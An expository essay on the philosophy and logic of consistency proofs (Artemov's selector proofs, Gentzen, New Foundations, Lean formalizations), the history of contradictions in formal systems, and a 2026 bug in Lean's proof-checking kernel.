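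Artemov (2026), in *Two Models of Consistency*, calls this the "vacuous consistency" trap and argues that he avoids it. On his account, a proof of T's consistency in T has two parts. The first is an ordinary mathematical argument that T is consistent, which would fail if T were inconsistent. The second is a formal version of that argument, which confirms only that the argument uses nothing beyond T. He adds that we now need to check only one finite proof instead of trusting infinitely many derivations.

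The first part of this reply seems right to me, but it implies that the ordinary argument, not the formal proof, should convince us. That argument uses PA's axioms to show that every line of any derivation is true by one of the partial definitions. People who accept these axioms will find it convincing, but they could already have argued that the axioms are true and therefore consistent. Artemov's 2024 paper concedes that the value of such a proof depends on how much we already trust the theory. The second part is less convincing, because checking the finite proof confirms only that PA proves a certain sentence, and we still have to trust PA to conclude that it is consistent.

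His argument does establish the less obvious point that anyone who accepts PA's axioms can explain, without going beyond them, why any particular derivation is free of contradictions.

### Does Con(PA) say more than that PA is consistent?

Artemov also argues that Con(PA) was never the right sentence for expressing PA's consistency. Con(PA) begins with "for every x", and in a nonstandard model x also ranges over the extra elements. One of these can make Con(PA) false, as in the models of PA* in the previous section. But none of them codes an actual derivation, and consistency concerns only actual derivations.

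Artemov proposes to represent consistency by an infinite list of sentences instead of the single sentence Con(PA): "0 does not code a derivation of 0=1", "1 does not code a derivation of 0=1", and so on. If PA is consistent, it proves every sentence on this list, so adding the list to PA as axioms yields no new theorems, whereas adding Con(PA) gives a stronger theory. Artemov infers that Con(PA) is strictly stronger than consistency, and that people commit a "strengthening fallacy" when they conclude from the unprovability of Con(PA) that consistency is unprovable.

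The main objection is that Con(PA) already means what Hilbert meant. As Visser argued against Kreisel, a consistency sentence is about the natural numbers. Nonstandard models help explain why PA does not prove the sentence, but they don't change what it means. If they did, they would change the meaning of every universal sentence. "Every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes" also ranges over extra elements in a nonstandard model, but nobody thinks its formal version is a stronger conjecture than Goldbach's.

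Artemov replies that the question is what PA can prove, and that PA has no way to restrict "for every x" to the actual numbers. He argues that a proof of Con(PA) would therefore have to exclude more than actual derivations, so the lack of such a proof in PA doesn't show that PA can't establish its consistency. In his survey he adds that even people who reject his infinite list can't use Con(PA) to show that consistency is unprovable, which would leave open whether it is provable.

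One of Artemov's own results makes this difficult to maintain. In *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, Artemov (2025) sets out to show that PA proves his list equivalent to consistency. To do this, he uses a partial truth definition to write a sentence of PA that expresses "every sentence on the list is true". He then shows that PA proves this sentence equivalent to Con(PA), the sentence "for every x, x does not code a derivation of 0=1". So the list is weaker than Con(PA) only as a collection of separate axioms, each about one number.

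The comparison with complete induction doesn't settle the matter either. Mathematicians state complete induction as a list of sentences because no single sentence of PA covers all properties, but consistency can be stated in a single sentence of PA.

### From "provable for each number" to "true for each number"

Suppose we accept that PA proves "for every x, the program's output on x is a PA-proof that x does not code a derivation of 0=1". To conclude that no x codes a derivation of 0=1, we also need to know that what these outputs prove is true. Statements that what a given theory proves is true are called reflection principles. PA does not prove the one needed here, because if it did, it would also prove Con(PA).

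Artemov replies that PA doesn't need the general principle, because it proves every particular case of it. For any particular number m and sentence A, PA proves "if m codes a PA-proof of A, then A". The reason is simple:

- If m does code a proof of A, then PA proves A, and hence also "if m codes a PA-proof of A, then A".
- If m does not code a proof of A, then PA proves this by calculation, and the "if … then" sentence follows because its first half is false.

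This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, which concerns the sentence "if *some* number codes a PA-proof of A, then A". Artemov calls the version for particular numbers "explicit reflection" and notes that Gödel mentioned it in a 1938 lecture. For any particular derivation, we can run the program to get its output m, then use explicit reflection to prove in PA that the derivation does not end in 0=1. Artemov thinks nothing more is needed, since consistency is about particular derivations.

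To check a particular derivation, we only need to see whether its last line is 0=1. We want a consistency proof because it would also cover the derivations that nobody has looked at, and for these we need the general principle that PA is right about every number on Artemov's list. This principle is equivalent to the consistency of PA. If some number did code a derivation of 0=1, PA would prove everything, including the false statement that this number does not code one.

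Critics also object that PA with selector proofs is no longer PA, because it lets infinitely many sentences count as proved at once. In a message headed *Provability of Consistency* (also the title of Artemov's later survey), Heck suggests that a system with "schematic" proofs might be worth studying but would be stronger than PA. Hilbert would then need a proof that this stronger system is consistent.

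Artemov answers that selector proofs add no theorems. If PA has a selector proof of a list of sentences, explicit reflection shows that each sentence already has an ordinary proof in PA. He compares the change to Lois Lane learning that Clark Kent is Superman, which adds to her knowledge but doesn't change Superman.

He is right about individual sentences, but Gadsby's result shows that people who treat selector proofs as establishing general claims accept exactly the universal sentences that PA proves when Con(PA) is added as an axiom. For universal sentences, accepting selector proofs in this way is therefore equivalent to assuming that PA is consistent.

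Chow (2019), in *Forward*, thinks that such results have long been known, and compares Artemov's conclusion with Detlefsen's earlier attempt to rescue Hilbert's programme. The survey *Current research on Gödel's incompleteness theorems* (2020) gives a more favourable assessment, concluding that Artemov's work vindicates Hilbert's programme "to some extent". That seems too generous, because Hilbert wanted to justify reasoning about the infinite to people who doubted it, but the proofs that Artemov's program writes rely on all of PA's induction axioms.

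### Short proofs that there is no short contradiction

Another way to divide consistency into finite pieces is to limit the length of the derivations. For each number n, there is a sentence "no proof of 0=1 in T has at most n symbols". If T is consistent, all these sentences are true, and T proves each of them, because there are only finitely many texts to check.

A proof that checks every text soon becomes too long to write down. With an alphabet of 15 symbols, there are more than 10¹¹⁷ texts of exactly 100 symbols. In 1986 the Czech logician Pavel Pudlák showed that for many theories, including PA and ZF, there are much shorter proofs. According to Grobner, the length of the proof in T grows at most polynomially, bounded by some fixed power of n, whereas the number of texts grows exponentially.

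Grobner points out that Pudlák's result already provides much of what is needed to build a selector. Given the code of a derivation, a program can compute the derivation's length, write out Pudlák's proof that no proof of 0=1 is that short, and extend it to a proof that this derivation doesn't end in 0=1. Pudlák's result is more informative than the existence of a selector because it also limits the length of the proofs.

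His sentences come close to what people need in practice, since nobody will ever write or check a derivation with, say, 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. But a proof in ZF that no ZF derivation of up to that length ends in a contradiction reassures only people who already trust ZF. If ZF is consistent, PA also proves this sentence, and that proof should convince anyone who trusts PA. The obvious way to find it, however, is to check every text with up to 10¹⁰⁰ symbols.

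## How do people prove theories consistent, and what do the proofs assume?

A consistency proof can reassure people who doubt a theory only if it relies on something other than that theory. Logicians have found several ways to construct such proofs, but each assumes something that a determined doubter could still reject.

### The natural numbers as a model

A model of a theory is a structure in which all its axioms are true. ZFC proves Peano arithmetic (PA) consistent by constructing one:

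1. There is a set containing 0, 1, 2 and so on, with addition and multiplication.
2. Every axiom of PA is true of these numbers.
3. The rules of inference lead only from truths to truths, and 0=1 is false, so no derivation in PA ends in 0=1.

The argument needs a definition of truth for all arithmetical sentences, which PA lacks. ZFC has one, since the true sentences form an infinite set in ZFC.

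Chow points out in *The Consistency of Arithmetic* that axioms much weaker than ZFC's are enough to prove PA consistent. The proof assumes that the sequence 0, 1, 2 and so on makes sense, but anyone who asks whether PA is consistent already assumes something similar about texts of any length. The proof must also assume that sentences like "for every x there is a y such that for every z …" are definitely true or false of the numbers, however many times "for every" and "there is" alternate. Voevodsky was unsure about this because no program can determine which of these sentences are true. Feferman, by contrast, found the proof completely convincing, even though he rejected the idea that infinite sets exist independently of us.

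People who regard infinite sets as a useful fiction can also accept that PA is consistent. Con(PA) is a universal sentence, so ZFC's proof of it shows that it is true as long as ZFC is consistent.

### Gentzen's proof

Gerhard Gentzen's 1936 proof avoids infinite sets. Apart from one assumption, it needs only primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a weak theory that William Tait identifies with finitary reasoning. The assumption concerns ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past the finite ones. After 0, 1, 2 and so on come ω, ω+1, ω+2, and later ω·2, ω², ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω). The ordinal ε0 (epsilon zero) is the first one after all those we can write with finite sums and finite towers of ω.

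Chow describes every ordinal below ε0 as a finite nested list, even though the theory sounds like it is about infinite objects. A list is either empty or a finite sequence of lists. It counts as an ordinal if its entries are ordinals that never increase from left to right. We compare two lists entry by entry, like words in a dictionary.

| List | Usual notation |
|---|---|
| | 0 |
| (( )) | 1 |
| (( ),) | 2 |
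| ((( ))) | ω |
| ((( )),) | ω+1 |
| ((( )), (( ))) | ω·2 |
| ((( ),)) | ω² |
| (((( )))) | ω^ω |

Gentzen assumed that no program outputs an endless falling sequence of these ordinals. A sequence that starts at ω must next move to some finite number n, and then it has at most n steps left. From ω·2 it might move to ω+n, reach ω after at most n more steps, and then move to a finite number. We can't say in advance how many steps a sequence will take, but it will end.

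Chow proves this for all ordinals below ε0 by induction on how deeply the lists are nested. If a sequence never rises, the first entries of its lists never rise either. These entries are less deeply nested, so by the result for shallower lists they eventually stop changing. The number of times the first entry is repeated also stops changing. The next entry after these repetitions is smaller, and it stops changing in the same way. The distinct entries found this way form a falling sequence of shallower ordinals, which must end, and by then the original sequence has stopped changing.

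PA can prove this for each depth of nesting separately, at least for sequences that its formulas define, but it has no single proof for all depths. Similarly, as the previous section showed, PA proves the consistency of each finite list of its axioms but not of all of them together.

Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε0 to each derivation in PA. He then gave a procedure that turns any derivation of 0=1 into another derivation of 0=1 with a smaller ordinal. For example, a derivation might prove by induction that every number has a property A, and then use this only to conclude that 5 has A. We can replace the induction with five ordinary steps, from 0 to 1, from 1 to 2, and so on up to 5. The new derivation may be longer, but its ordinal is smaller because, roughly speaking, an induction counts as ω repetitions of its step, and only five remain. Other simplifications replace a complicated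 intermediate sentence with simpler ones. Derivations with more complicated sentences need ordinals with higher towers of exponents, and PA's sentences can be arbitrarily complicated, so no ordinal below ε0 is large enough for all derivations.

If PA had a derivation of 0=1, repeating the procedure would produce an endless falling sequence of ordinals. Freund (2018) confirms in *Consistency of PA, again*, a message to a logicians' mailing list, that PRA proves this implication. PRA together with Gentzen's assumption therefore proves Con(PA).

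Chow also explains the proof as a game, following Tait. You start with an arithmetical sentence and win if you reach a true calculation, such as 2+3=5. If a sentence begins with "some number" or joins two parts by "or", you choose the number or the part, and you may come back later and choose again. If it begins with "every number" or joins two parts by "and", your opponent chooses.

Suppose the game is played with the sentence "either program P halts after some number of steps, or P is still running after every number of steps". You choose the second part, and your opponent names a number, such as 1,000. If P is still running after 1,000 steps, you have won. If it isn't, you go back, choose the first part and name 1,000 yourself. So you can always win without knowing whether P halts. Gentzen showed how to construct a winning strategy for any sentence that PA proves, and the ordinals guarantee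 that the game ends. No strategy wins with 0=1, so PA can't prove it. The proof doesn't assume that complicated sentences are true or false, an assumption Voevodsky doubted.

Neither PA nor PRA with Gentzen's assumption proves everything the other does. PRA with Gentzen's assumption proves Con(PA), which PA does not, but it does not prove many of PA's theorems because it lacks induction for complicated properties.

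Opinions differ about how much the proof achieves. MathPages' *Is Arithmetic Consistent?* argues that it is pointless to settle doubts about arithmetic with an even more dubious principle, and quotes the logician Stephen Kleene, who left the question to individual judgement. Voevodsky objected that Gentzen had merely claimed the principle was self-evident. Chow replies that Gentzen gave an inductive argument for it that is not unusual by mathematicians' standards. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour used a far stronger form of induction to prove their graph minor theorem, and nobody seems to have rejected the theorem for that reason. Chow concedes, however, that all the known justifications of the principle seem to involve infinite collections, although the principle itself is about programs and finite lists. The proof is therefore most useful to people who find this principle clear but are unsure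 about induction for every property that PA can express.

Harvey Friedman found a proof for people who trust everyday mathematics but consider such induction principles artificially strong. He announced that if PA is inconsistent, so is a weak set of axioms plus a version of the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, which is taught in first analysis courses. This version states that any infinite sequence of fractions between two fixed bounds has a subsequence whose terms get closer and closer together. Chow explains that this principle lets mathematicians form the set of all programs that halt, and that repeating the construction gives every induction axiom of PA.

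### Translating one theory into another

Kurt Gödel and Gentzen independently showed that PA is consistent if Heyting arithmetic is. Heyting arithmetic has the same axioms as PA but uses intuitionistic logic, which omits the law of excluded middle ("A or not-A"). Intuitionists accept "A or B" only if they have a way of establishing one of the two.

The proof translates each sentence of PA into one that intuitionists can accept. "A or B" becomes "not both not-A and not-B", and "some number has property P" becomes "not every number lacks P". The law of excluded middle becomes "not both not-A and not-not-A", which is provable in intuitionistic logic. The translation turns every proof in PA into a proof in Heyting arithmetic and leaves 0=1 unchanged, so a proof of 0=1 in PA would become one in Heyting arithmetic. So if PA is inconsistent, excluded middle isn't the cause. The proof doesn't help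 people who doubt induction, because Heyting arithmetic has the same induction axioms.

Similar translations show that adding the axioms of regularity and choice to the other axioms of set theory does not introduce a contradiction. Ligocki and House explain how these translations connect ZF without regularity, ZF, and ZFC, which is ZF with choice. Regularity rules out, for example, a set whose only member is itself. Choice states that, given any collection of nonempty sets, there is a way of picking one member from each.

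Both steps use only some of the sets. The first uses those in a hierarchy that begins with the empty set and adds, at each stage, all sets whose members have already appeared. Every set appears later than its members, so none contains itself, and regularity holds. The second uses Gödel's "constructible" sets, where each stage adds only the sets that a formula can define from those already present. In ZF, we can order all these definitions, so we can pick from each nonempty set the member with the earliest definition, and the axiom of choice holds.

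Suppose that someone derived a contradiction in ZFC. We could turn it into a contradiction in ZF as follows:

1. Wherever the derivation mentions "every set" or "some set", write "every constructible set" or "some constructible set".
2. Before each translated axiom, insert a proof of it in ZF.
3. Leave the logical steps alone, since they are still valid.

This translation is a mechanical operation on finite texts, so PRA proves that if ZF is consistent, then ZFC is too. The translation does not give a proof in ZF that ZFC is consistent. ZF proves each translated axiom separately, but no formula of ZF picks out all the sentences true of the constructible sets, just as no formula of PA picks out the true sentences of arithmetic.

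MathPages points out that a relative consistency proof increases our confidence in a theory only if the theory it assumes is more evidently consistent. Proving ZFC consistent relative to ZF can therefore help, because some mathematicians trusted ZF but were suspicious of the axiom of choice, but proving PA consistent relative to ZF does not, since hardly anyone trusts ZF more than PA.

### Carneiro's proof that ZF is consistent

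Barring bugs in the checker, a proof-checking program can confirm the steps of a consistency proof, but the proof still depends on its assumptions. An example is Carneiro's proof in Lean that ZF is consistent, mentioned earlier in connection with the halting problem. Lean's logic deals with types of objects, such as the type of numbers, so the proof has to construct sets first. It represents a set as a tree with a branch for each member, where each branch is also a tree. Two trees represent the same set if they differ only in the order and repetition of their branches.

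These trees easily satisfy most of ZF's axioms. Replacement is the exception. It states that if a rule assigns exactly one set to each member of a set, then the assigned sets also form a set. To build the tree for that set, we need the assigned sets. In Lean, a proof that exactly one suitable set exists does not give us the set, but Lean's axiom of choice does. Lean's mathematical library uses this axiom to build a model of ZFC, which *ZFLean* (2026) uses as its foundation.

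Carneiro manages without choice by using a kind of recursion that Lean permits even when only a proof guarantees that it will end. The recursion reconstructs an ordinal from a mere description of it. It first calls itself to compute a smaller ordinal, uses the result to list the names of further ordinals, and then calls itself on those that exist. This works for ordinals that can be reached from smaller ones by a definable rule, and there are two possibilities:

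- If every ordinal can be reached in this way (apart from a few simple kinds that need no such rule), replacement holds, and the trees are a model of ZF.
- If some ordinal can't be, the sets that appear before that stage in the hierarchy are already a model of ZF.

In both cases ZF is consistent. The proof is about 2,000 lines long. Carneiro also shows that its one hypothesis, excluded middle, can be weakened to the double negation of excluded middle. It is an open question whether Lean's logic can prove the result without any such hypothesis.

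Anthropic's Claude models proposed the recursion and the way of reaching larger ordinals from smaller ones, and wrote most of the Lean code. Carneiro reports that several earlier arguments were wrong and only formalization revealed a gap in one of the handwritten proofs. Lean's check is therefore important here, but it won't persuade people who doubt ZF, because Lean's logic assumes something that ZF does not.

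### New Foundations

The set theory New Foundations is an example of how the assumptions behind a consistency proof can shrink over time. If every property determined a set, there would be a set of all sets that are not members of themselves. That set would be a member of itself if and only if it was not, which is Russell's paradox. Type theory avoids the paradox by sorting objects into levels and requiring the members of a set to come from the level just below it. Quine noticed that whatever is provable about one level is provable about all higher ones, and in New Foundations he proposed treating all the levels as one.

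In New Foundations, a property determines a set if we can number its variables so that y's number is one higher than x's wherever "x is a member of y" appears, and the two numbers are the same wherever "x equals y" appears. We can't number "x is not a member of x" this way, but we can number "x equals x", so there is a set of everything, which is a member of itself.

Nobody found a paradox, but nobody could prove that there was none. In 1953 Ernst Specker proved that New Foundations refutes the axiom of choice, which surprised everyone. Holmes (2026), in *Some context for the recent proof*, recounts how confidence slowly returned. In 1969 Ronald Jensen proved the consistency of NFU, a variant that allows many different objects without members:

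1. Ordinary set theory has a hierarchy of levels, and any infinite rising selection of them can serve as the levels of a type theory. The surplus sets that appear when we skip levels can count as objects without members.
2. A contradiction that resulted from merging the levels would use only finitely many sentences. It is therefore enough to find a selection in which these sentences are true of one level exactly if they are true of the next.
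3. Ramsey's theorem, a result about unavoidable patterns in large collections, guarantees that there is such a selection.

New Foundations itself allows only one object without members, so this argument doesn't apply to it. In 1995 Randall Holmes showed that New Foundations is consistent exactly if "tangled type theory" is. In that theory, a set's members at any lower level determine its members at all other lower levels. Holmes found tangled type theory so strange that he no longer had a belief about whether New Foundations was consistent.

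From 2010 Holmes claimed to have a proof that New Foundations is consistent, but it was so complicated that other experts could not confirm it. The logician Thomas Forster thought it was probably correct but couldn't vouch for it, according to the mailing-list message *The consistency of NF in Lean?*. Sky Wilshaw settled the matter by constructing a model of tangled type theory in Lean. *New Foundations is consistent* (Wilshaw 2024) explains that readers don't have to check the long construction, but they do have to check that the twelve axioms written in Lean are the intended ones. When Holmes gave his account in March 2026, the step from tangled type theory to New Foundations had still been proved only on paper, though the proof was fairly standard.

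The proof can be carried out in ZFC. Holmes suspected that New Foundations was no stronger than type theory with an axiom of infinity, which is much weaker than ZFC, but he did not know how to prove it. The Lean proof that accompanied the 192-state machine confirmed this in November 2026 by using a simpler theory, NFU with an axiom of infinity, to reproduce New Foundations. According to the account that theHigherGeometer quotes, GPT-6 Astra found the argument and Claude turned it into Lean code. People who doubt ZFC but accept the modest set theory that most mathematics needs now have a reason to believe that New Foundations is consistent.

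### Ranking theories

These results let logicians rank theories by consistency strength. A theory T ranks above S if T proves Con(S). Two theories have the same rank if a weak theory such as PRA proves that each is consistent if the other is. If T is consistent and includes PRA, it cannot both rank above S and have the same rank as S. If T proved Con(S), and PRA proved that T is consistent if S is, then T would prove Con(T), which the second theorem rules out.

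In the table, each theory proves the consistency of all those in the rows above it.

| Theory | Theories with the same consistency strength |
|---|---|
| PRA | PA with induction only for existential properties |
| PA | Heyting arithmetic |
| Type theory with an axiom of infinity | NFU with an axiom of infinity, New Foundations |
| ZF | ZF without regularity, ZFC |
| Lean's logic with choice | ZFC with, for each number n, an axiom stating that there are n inaccessible cardinals |

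PRA with Gentzen's assumption ranks above PA because it proves PA consistent, although it does not prove every theorem of PA. The axiom of infinity makes type theory much stronger. Without it, the theory is weaker than PA, as Holmes (2015) notes in *Quine's "New Foundations" is consistent*. For the theories in the last row, Bresolin and Mamino prove more than consistency. They show that every arithmetical sentence provable in Lean is also provable in ZFC with enough inaccessible cardinals.

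### The regress argument

Any theory we use to prove T consistent must rank above T, and we could ask for a proof that this theory is consistent too. *Mathematical Knowledge* (Studtmann 2007), a message to the same mailing list, states the resulting argument without endorsing it. On this argument, a consistency proof for a sufficiently strong theory needs a stronger theory, which is more likely to be inconsistent. We shouldn't believe what the stronger theory proves until we know that it is consistent, which requires an even stronger theory, and so on without end. If the argument is right, nobody can know that arithmetic is consistent.

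If the consistency of T implies that of S, then T is at least as likely to be inconsistent as S. But the conclusion of any valid proof is at least as likely to be true as its premises are to all be true. Euclid's theorem that there are infinitely many primes, for example, is at least as likely to be true as the axioms from which we derive it. People still learn from proofs because they may have been confident of the premises and unsure of the conclusion. Someone who finds Gentzen's assumption obvious but doubts PA can therefore learn from his proof.

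The argument also needs the premise that we may not rely on a theory until we have proved it consistent. That premise would rule out knowledge of every theorem, not just knowledge of consistency. For example, the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational uses axioms about numbers, so we couldn't accept it until we had proved those axioms consistent, and that proof would need axioms too. As Chow remarks, every proof has to take something for granted, and this is obvious even without Gödel's theorem.

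In Studtmann's version, we can still know whether a conclusion follows from given axioms, since we can check the proof. Chow considers someone who accepts only this kind of knowledge, a "strict formalist" for whom mathematical symbols have no meaning. Such a person can check any particular proof but has no conclusive reason to believe a computer will never find positive whole numbers a and b with a² = 2b². The strict formalist can't explain how mathematicians regularly make correct predictions of this kind. The strict formalist also can't appeal to the second incompleteness theorem, because it is a general claim about all the derivations in a theory, and we know it only through mathematical reasoning.

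*the consistency of arithmetic is unknowable*, an online essay, defends the different premise that the highest standard of knowledge about a theory's consistency is a proof in the theory itself. It dismisses Gentzen's proof and proofs that use models because they depend on outside principles. But every inconsistent theory proves its own consistency, and, as Franzén argued, a theory's proof of its own consistency wouldn't remove anyone's doubts.

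Chow concludes that by the usual standards of mathematics the consistency of PA is a theorem, although Edward Nelson, a Princeton mathematician who distrusted even PRA, called it an open problem. People can adopt stricter standards, but then they have to give up other results too. For example, the axiom system RCA₀, which roughly covers the mathematics that computers can carry out, cannot prove Con(PA), the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem or Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

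This reply is less effective for ZFC. Holmes says that type theory with an axiom of infinity is enough for all mathematics outside technical set theory. People who reject the known consistency proofs for ZFC, and even ZFC itself, therefore lose little of ordinary mathematics. Gentzen's proof replaced the axioms of PA with a single principle that a doubter might find clearer, but no proof does this for ZFC.

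## What evidence short of proof is there that our mathematical theories are consistent?

Every known consistency proof for Peano arithmetic (PA) or ZFC assumes something that a doubter can reject, so confidence in these theories also depends on experience. Mathematicians have worked with both for about a century without meeting a contradiction. Some theories by capable logicians turned out to be inconsistent, and how people found those contradictions helps us judge how strong this evidence is.

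### Russell's paradox in Frege's logic

The German logician Gottlob Frege wanted to derive arithmetic from logic alone, and in 1893 he published the first volume of *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* (Basic Laws of Arithmetic). In his system every concept, such as "even number", has an extension, an object that plays the part of the collection of things to which the concept applies. One of his axioms states when two extensions are identical:

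**Law V.** The extension of F is the extension of G if and only if F and G apply to exactly the same objects.

Frege remarked in the foreword that if anyone disputed his system, it would be over this law. In June 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him describing a contradiction.

Extensions are objects, so we can ask whether a concept applies to its own extension. The concept "even number" does not, because the collection of all even numbers is not an even number. Let R be the concept "is the extension of some concept that does not apply to it", and let r be the extension of R.

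1. Suppose R does not apply to r. Then r is the extension of a concept that does not apply to it, namely R. But that is what it takes for R to apply to r. The supposition refutes itself, so R applies to r.
2. By the definition of R, r is therefore the extension of some concept F that does not apply to r.
3. Both F and R have r as their extension. By Law V, they apply to the same objects.
4. F does not apply to r, so R does not apply to r either. This contradicts step 1.

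Frege replied within a week. The second volume was already at the printer, and he added an appendix with a weaker law, on which two concepts have the same extension if they agree about every object other than that extension. The Polish logician Stanisław Leśniewski showed in 1938 that under this law there cannot be two different objects, so the law is useless for arithmetic.

The lasting repair came from Ernst Zermelo's axioms of 1908, from which ZFC developed. They allow a condition only to select members from a set that we already have. Given any set a, let r be the set of members of a that are not members of themselves. If r were a member of a, it would be a member of itself exactly if it were not, so r is not a member of a. Russell's argument now proves that no set contains everything.

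### Four later contradictions

| System | Assumption that failed | Who derived a contradiction | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frege's logic, 1893 | Law V | Russell, 1902 | Zermelo's axioms and Russell's theory of types, both 1908 |
| Alonzo Church's logic, 1932 | Any function can take any function as input, including itself, and the result can be a sentence | Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser, 1935 | The part about functions alone, 1936; a version with types, 1940 |
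| W. V. Quine's *Mathematical Logic*, 1940 | A condition that mentions all classes can determine a set | Rosser, 1942 | A narrower axiom by Hao Wang, in the edition of 1951 |
| Per Martin-Löf's type theory, 1971 | There is a type of all types, and it is one of them | Jean-Yves Girard, 1972 | A hierarchy of types, each belonging to the next |
| William Reinhardt's axiom for set theory, 1967 | The universe of sets has a faithful but different copy inside itself | Kenneth Kunen, 1971 | Weaker axioms about parts of the universe |

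Church tried to block Russell's paradox in his logical system by restricting the law of excluded middle. In 1933 he proposed to test a revised version by deriving consequences until he reached a contradiction, or until he had gone far enough to make it "empirically probable" that there was none. He added that nobody had better evidence for other systems of comparable scope. Two years later his students Kleene and Rosser derived a contradiction in his system.

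Their proof was long, but in 1942 Haskell Curry found a short argument that systems of this kind are inconsistent. Let c be the function that turns any x into the sentence "if x applied to itself is true, then 0=1". Applying c to itself gives a sentence S, which is "if S is true, then 0=1".

- Assume S. Then "if S, then 0=1" holds as well, since that is what S says, and therefore 0=1.
- We have now proved "if S, then 0=1" without any assumption, and this sentence is S.
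- So S is true, and 0=1.

The argument uses neither negation nor excluded middle, so Church's precaution could not have helped. The part of his system that survived, the lambda calculus, became a standard way of describing computation.

Quine's *Mathematical Logic* extended New Foundations by adding large classes that are not members of anything. The first edition allowed a condition that determines a set to mention these large classes, and Rosser used this to derive Cesare Burali-Forti's paradox, in which the series of all ordinals itself has an ordinal that would have to be larger than every ordinal. Wang's axiom allows the conditions to mention only sets. He proved that the new system is consistent if New Foundations is, so Wilshaw's computer-checked proof now covers the new system too.

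Girard also adapted Burali-Forti's paradox to derive a contradiction from the assumption of a type of all types. His result is a warning about consistency proofs. Martin-Löf's 1971 paper included an argument that would have implied its theory was consistent, but the argument relied on the same assumption, so it could not rule out the contradiction.

Reinhardt's axiom says that every set x has a counterpart j(x), that some set differs from its counterpart, and that a statement is true of given sets exactly when it is true of their counterparts. Kunen's refutation uses the axiom of choice, so it does not show that Reinhardt's axiom contradicts ZF, which omits choice. Unlike Frege's law, Reinhardt's axiom was an extreme proposal in set theory that specialists were testing, and no ordinary mathematics depended on it.

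### Nelson's claim that arithmetic is inconsistent

Edward Nelson distrusted even PRA. He objected that induction explains the numbers by means of properties that refer to all the numbers. On 26 September 2011 he announced that he could derive a contradiction in arithmetic, with an argument that built on a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's and a proof by Shira Kritchman and Ran Raz.

A number is complex, for a given length ℓ, if no program of at most ℓ symbols prints it. Chaitin showed that if a theory T is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, then for large enough ℓ, T cannot prove that any specific number is complex. If it could, a program of at most ℓ symbols could search T's proofs for the first such result and print the number, which would then not be complex.

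Kritchman and Raz give another proof of the second incompleteness theorem. They take a list of numbers slightly longer than the list of short programs, so at least one number on it is complex. If exactly one were complex, T could prove that it is by running the short programs that print all the others, but Chaitin's theorem rules this out. So at least two are complex. If exactly two were, T could prove that both are complex in the same way. Repeating the argument leads to the false conclusion that every number on the list is complex. Each step assumes that T is consistent, so if T could prove its own consistency, it could carry out the whole argument and would contradict itself.

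Nelson tried to turn the proof into an actual contradiction. In place of Con(T), he used a series of limited consistency claims that arithmetic can prove, each covering proofs up to a certain complexity. Within days Terence Tao explained the gap in a blog comment, and Daniel Tausk found it independently. At each step, the program in Chaitin's argument must contain a description of the current limit on complexity. The argument has more than 2^ℓ steps, too many for every limit to have a short description, so at some step the program is longer than ℓ symbols and Chaitin's theorem no longer applies. Nelson withdrew the claim on 1 October.

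### Voevodsky's case for taking the possibility seriously

In his 2010 lecture Voevodsky argued that many mathematicians feel they know PA to be consistent, and that they should either explain where this knowledge comes from or admit that the feeling may be an illusion. He did not claim to have found a contradiction, but he thought an illusion was plausible because induction applies to properties so complicated that nobody has a method for telling which numbers have them. He suggested using systems in which people can test each proof for reliability, so that results with reliable proofs would survive even if the system were inconsistent.

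Gentzen's proof answers part of this, but Voevodsky also had reason to distrust the feeling of certainty. In 1991 he and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem about describing geometric spaces algebraically. In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that the theorem was false but did not identify the faulty step in its proof, and Voevodsky went on believing the proof until 2013.

For fifteen years, mathematicians had both a published proof of a statement and an argument for its negation. Nobody concluded that ZFC was inconsistent, and the contradiction was due to a mistake in the 1991 proof. Voevodsky gave this experience as one reason for turning to computer-checked proofs.

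### Wrong proofs, faulty checkers and inconsistent axioms

When somebody presents a proof of something false, there are three possible explanations:

- **A wrong proof.** Some step does not follow from earlier ones, so the text is not a derivation at all.
- **A bug in a proof checker.** The text is not a derivation, but the program accepts it.
- **Inconsistent axioms.** The text is a derivation, and the axioms really do lead to a falsehood.

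Only inconsistent axioms would show that the theory is inconsistent. One case shows how people tell the possibilities apart. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture says that if we start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, we always reach 1. Lean's kernel, the small program that makes the final check of every proof, accepted the disproof, as did a version of nanoda, a separate checker written in a different programming language.

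The proof was invalid. De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean lets users define new types of object in terms of other types. For some nested definitions, the kernel built an auxiliary type that left out anything the definition named but never used. The kernel therefore never checked the omitted parts, and an ill-formed expression there could lead to a proof of any sentence. Nanoda did check those parts, but because of an unrelated bug it happened to accept the ill-formed expression in Kumar's file.

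On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction. The developers had a fix ready an hour later and released it the same day (Lean 2026). The fault was in the program and not in Lean's logic, because the written rules require the check that the kernel left out. The status of the conjecture did not change.

Lawrence Paulson, whose own system Isabelle has also had such bugs, thinks that a checker should have very few basic rules, from which users should derive everything else (*Why is it all in the kernel?*, 2026). The fault in Lean's kernel was in its built-in recursive types. Paulson also wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda,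 an independent checker, had caught all of them.

A contradiction from September 2026 did involve an inconsistent axiom, though not one of Lean's standard ones. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a function that extracts part of a text. When the requested part was at an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition gave the empty text, but the compiled program returned the whole text. Lean has an optional command that accepts the compiled program's output as an axiom. With that axiom, Lean proved that an empty text is not empty, and from this proved Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The additional axiom appears in Lean's list of the axioms the proof uses.

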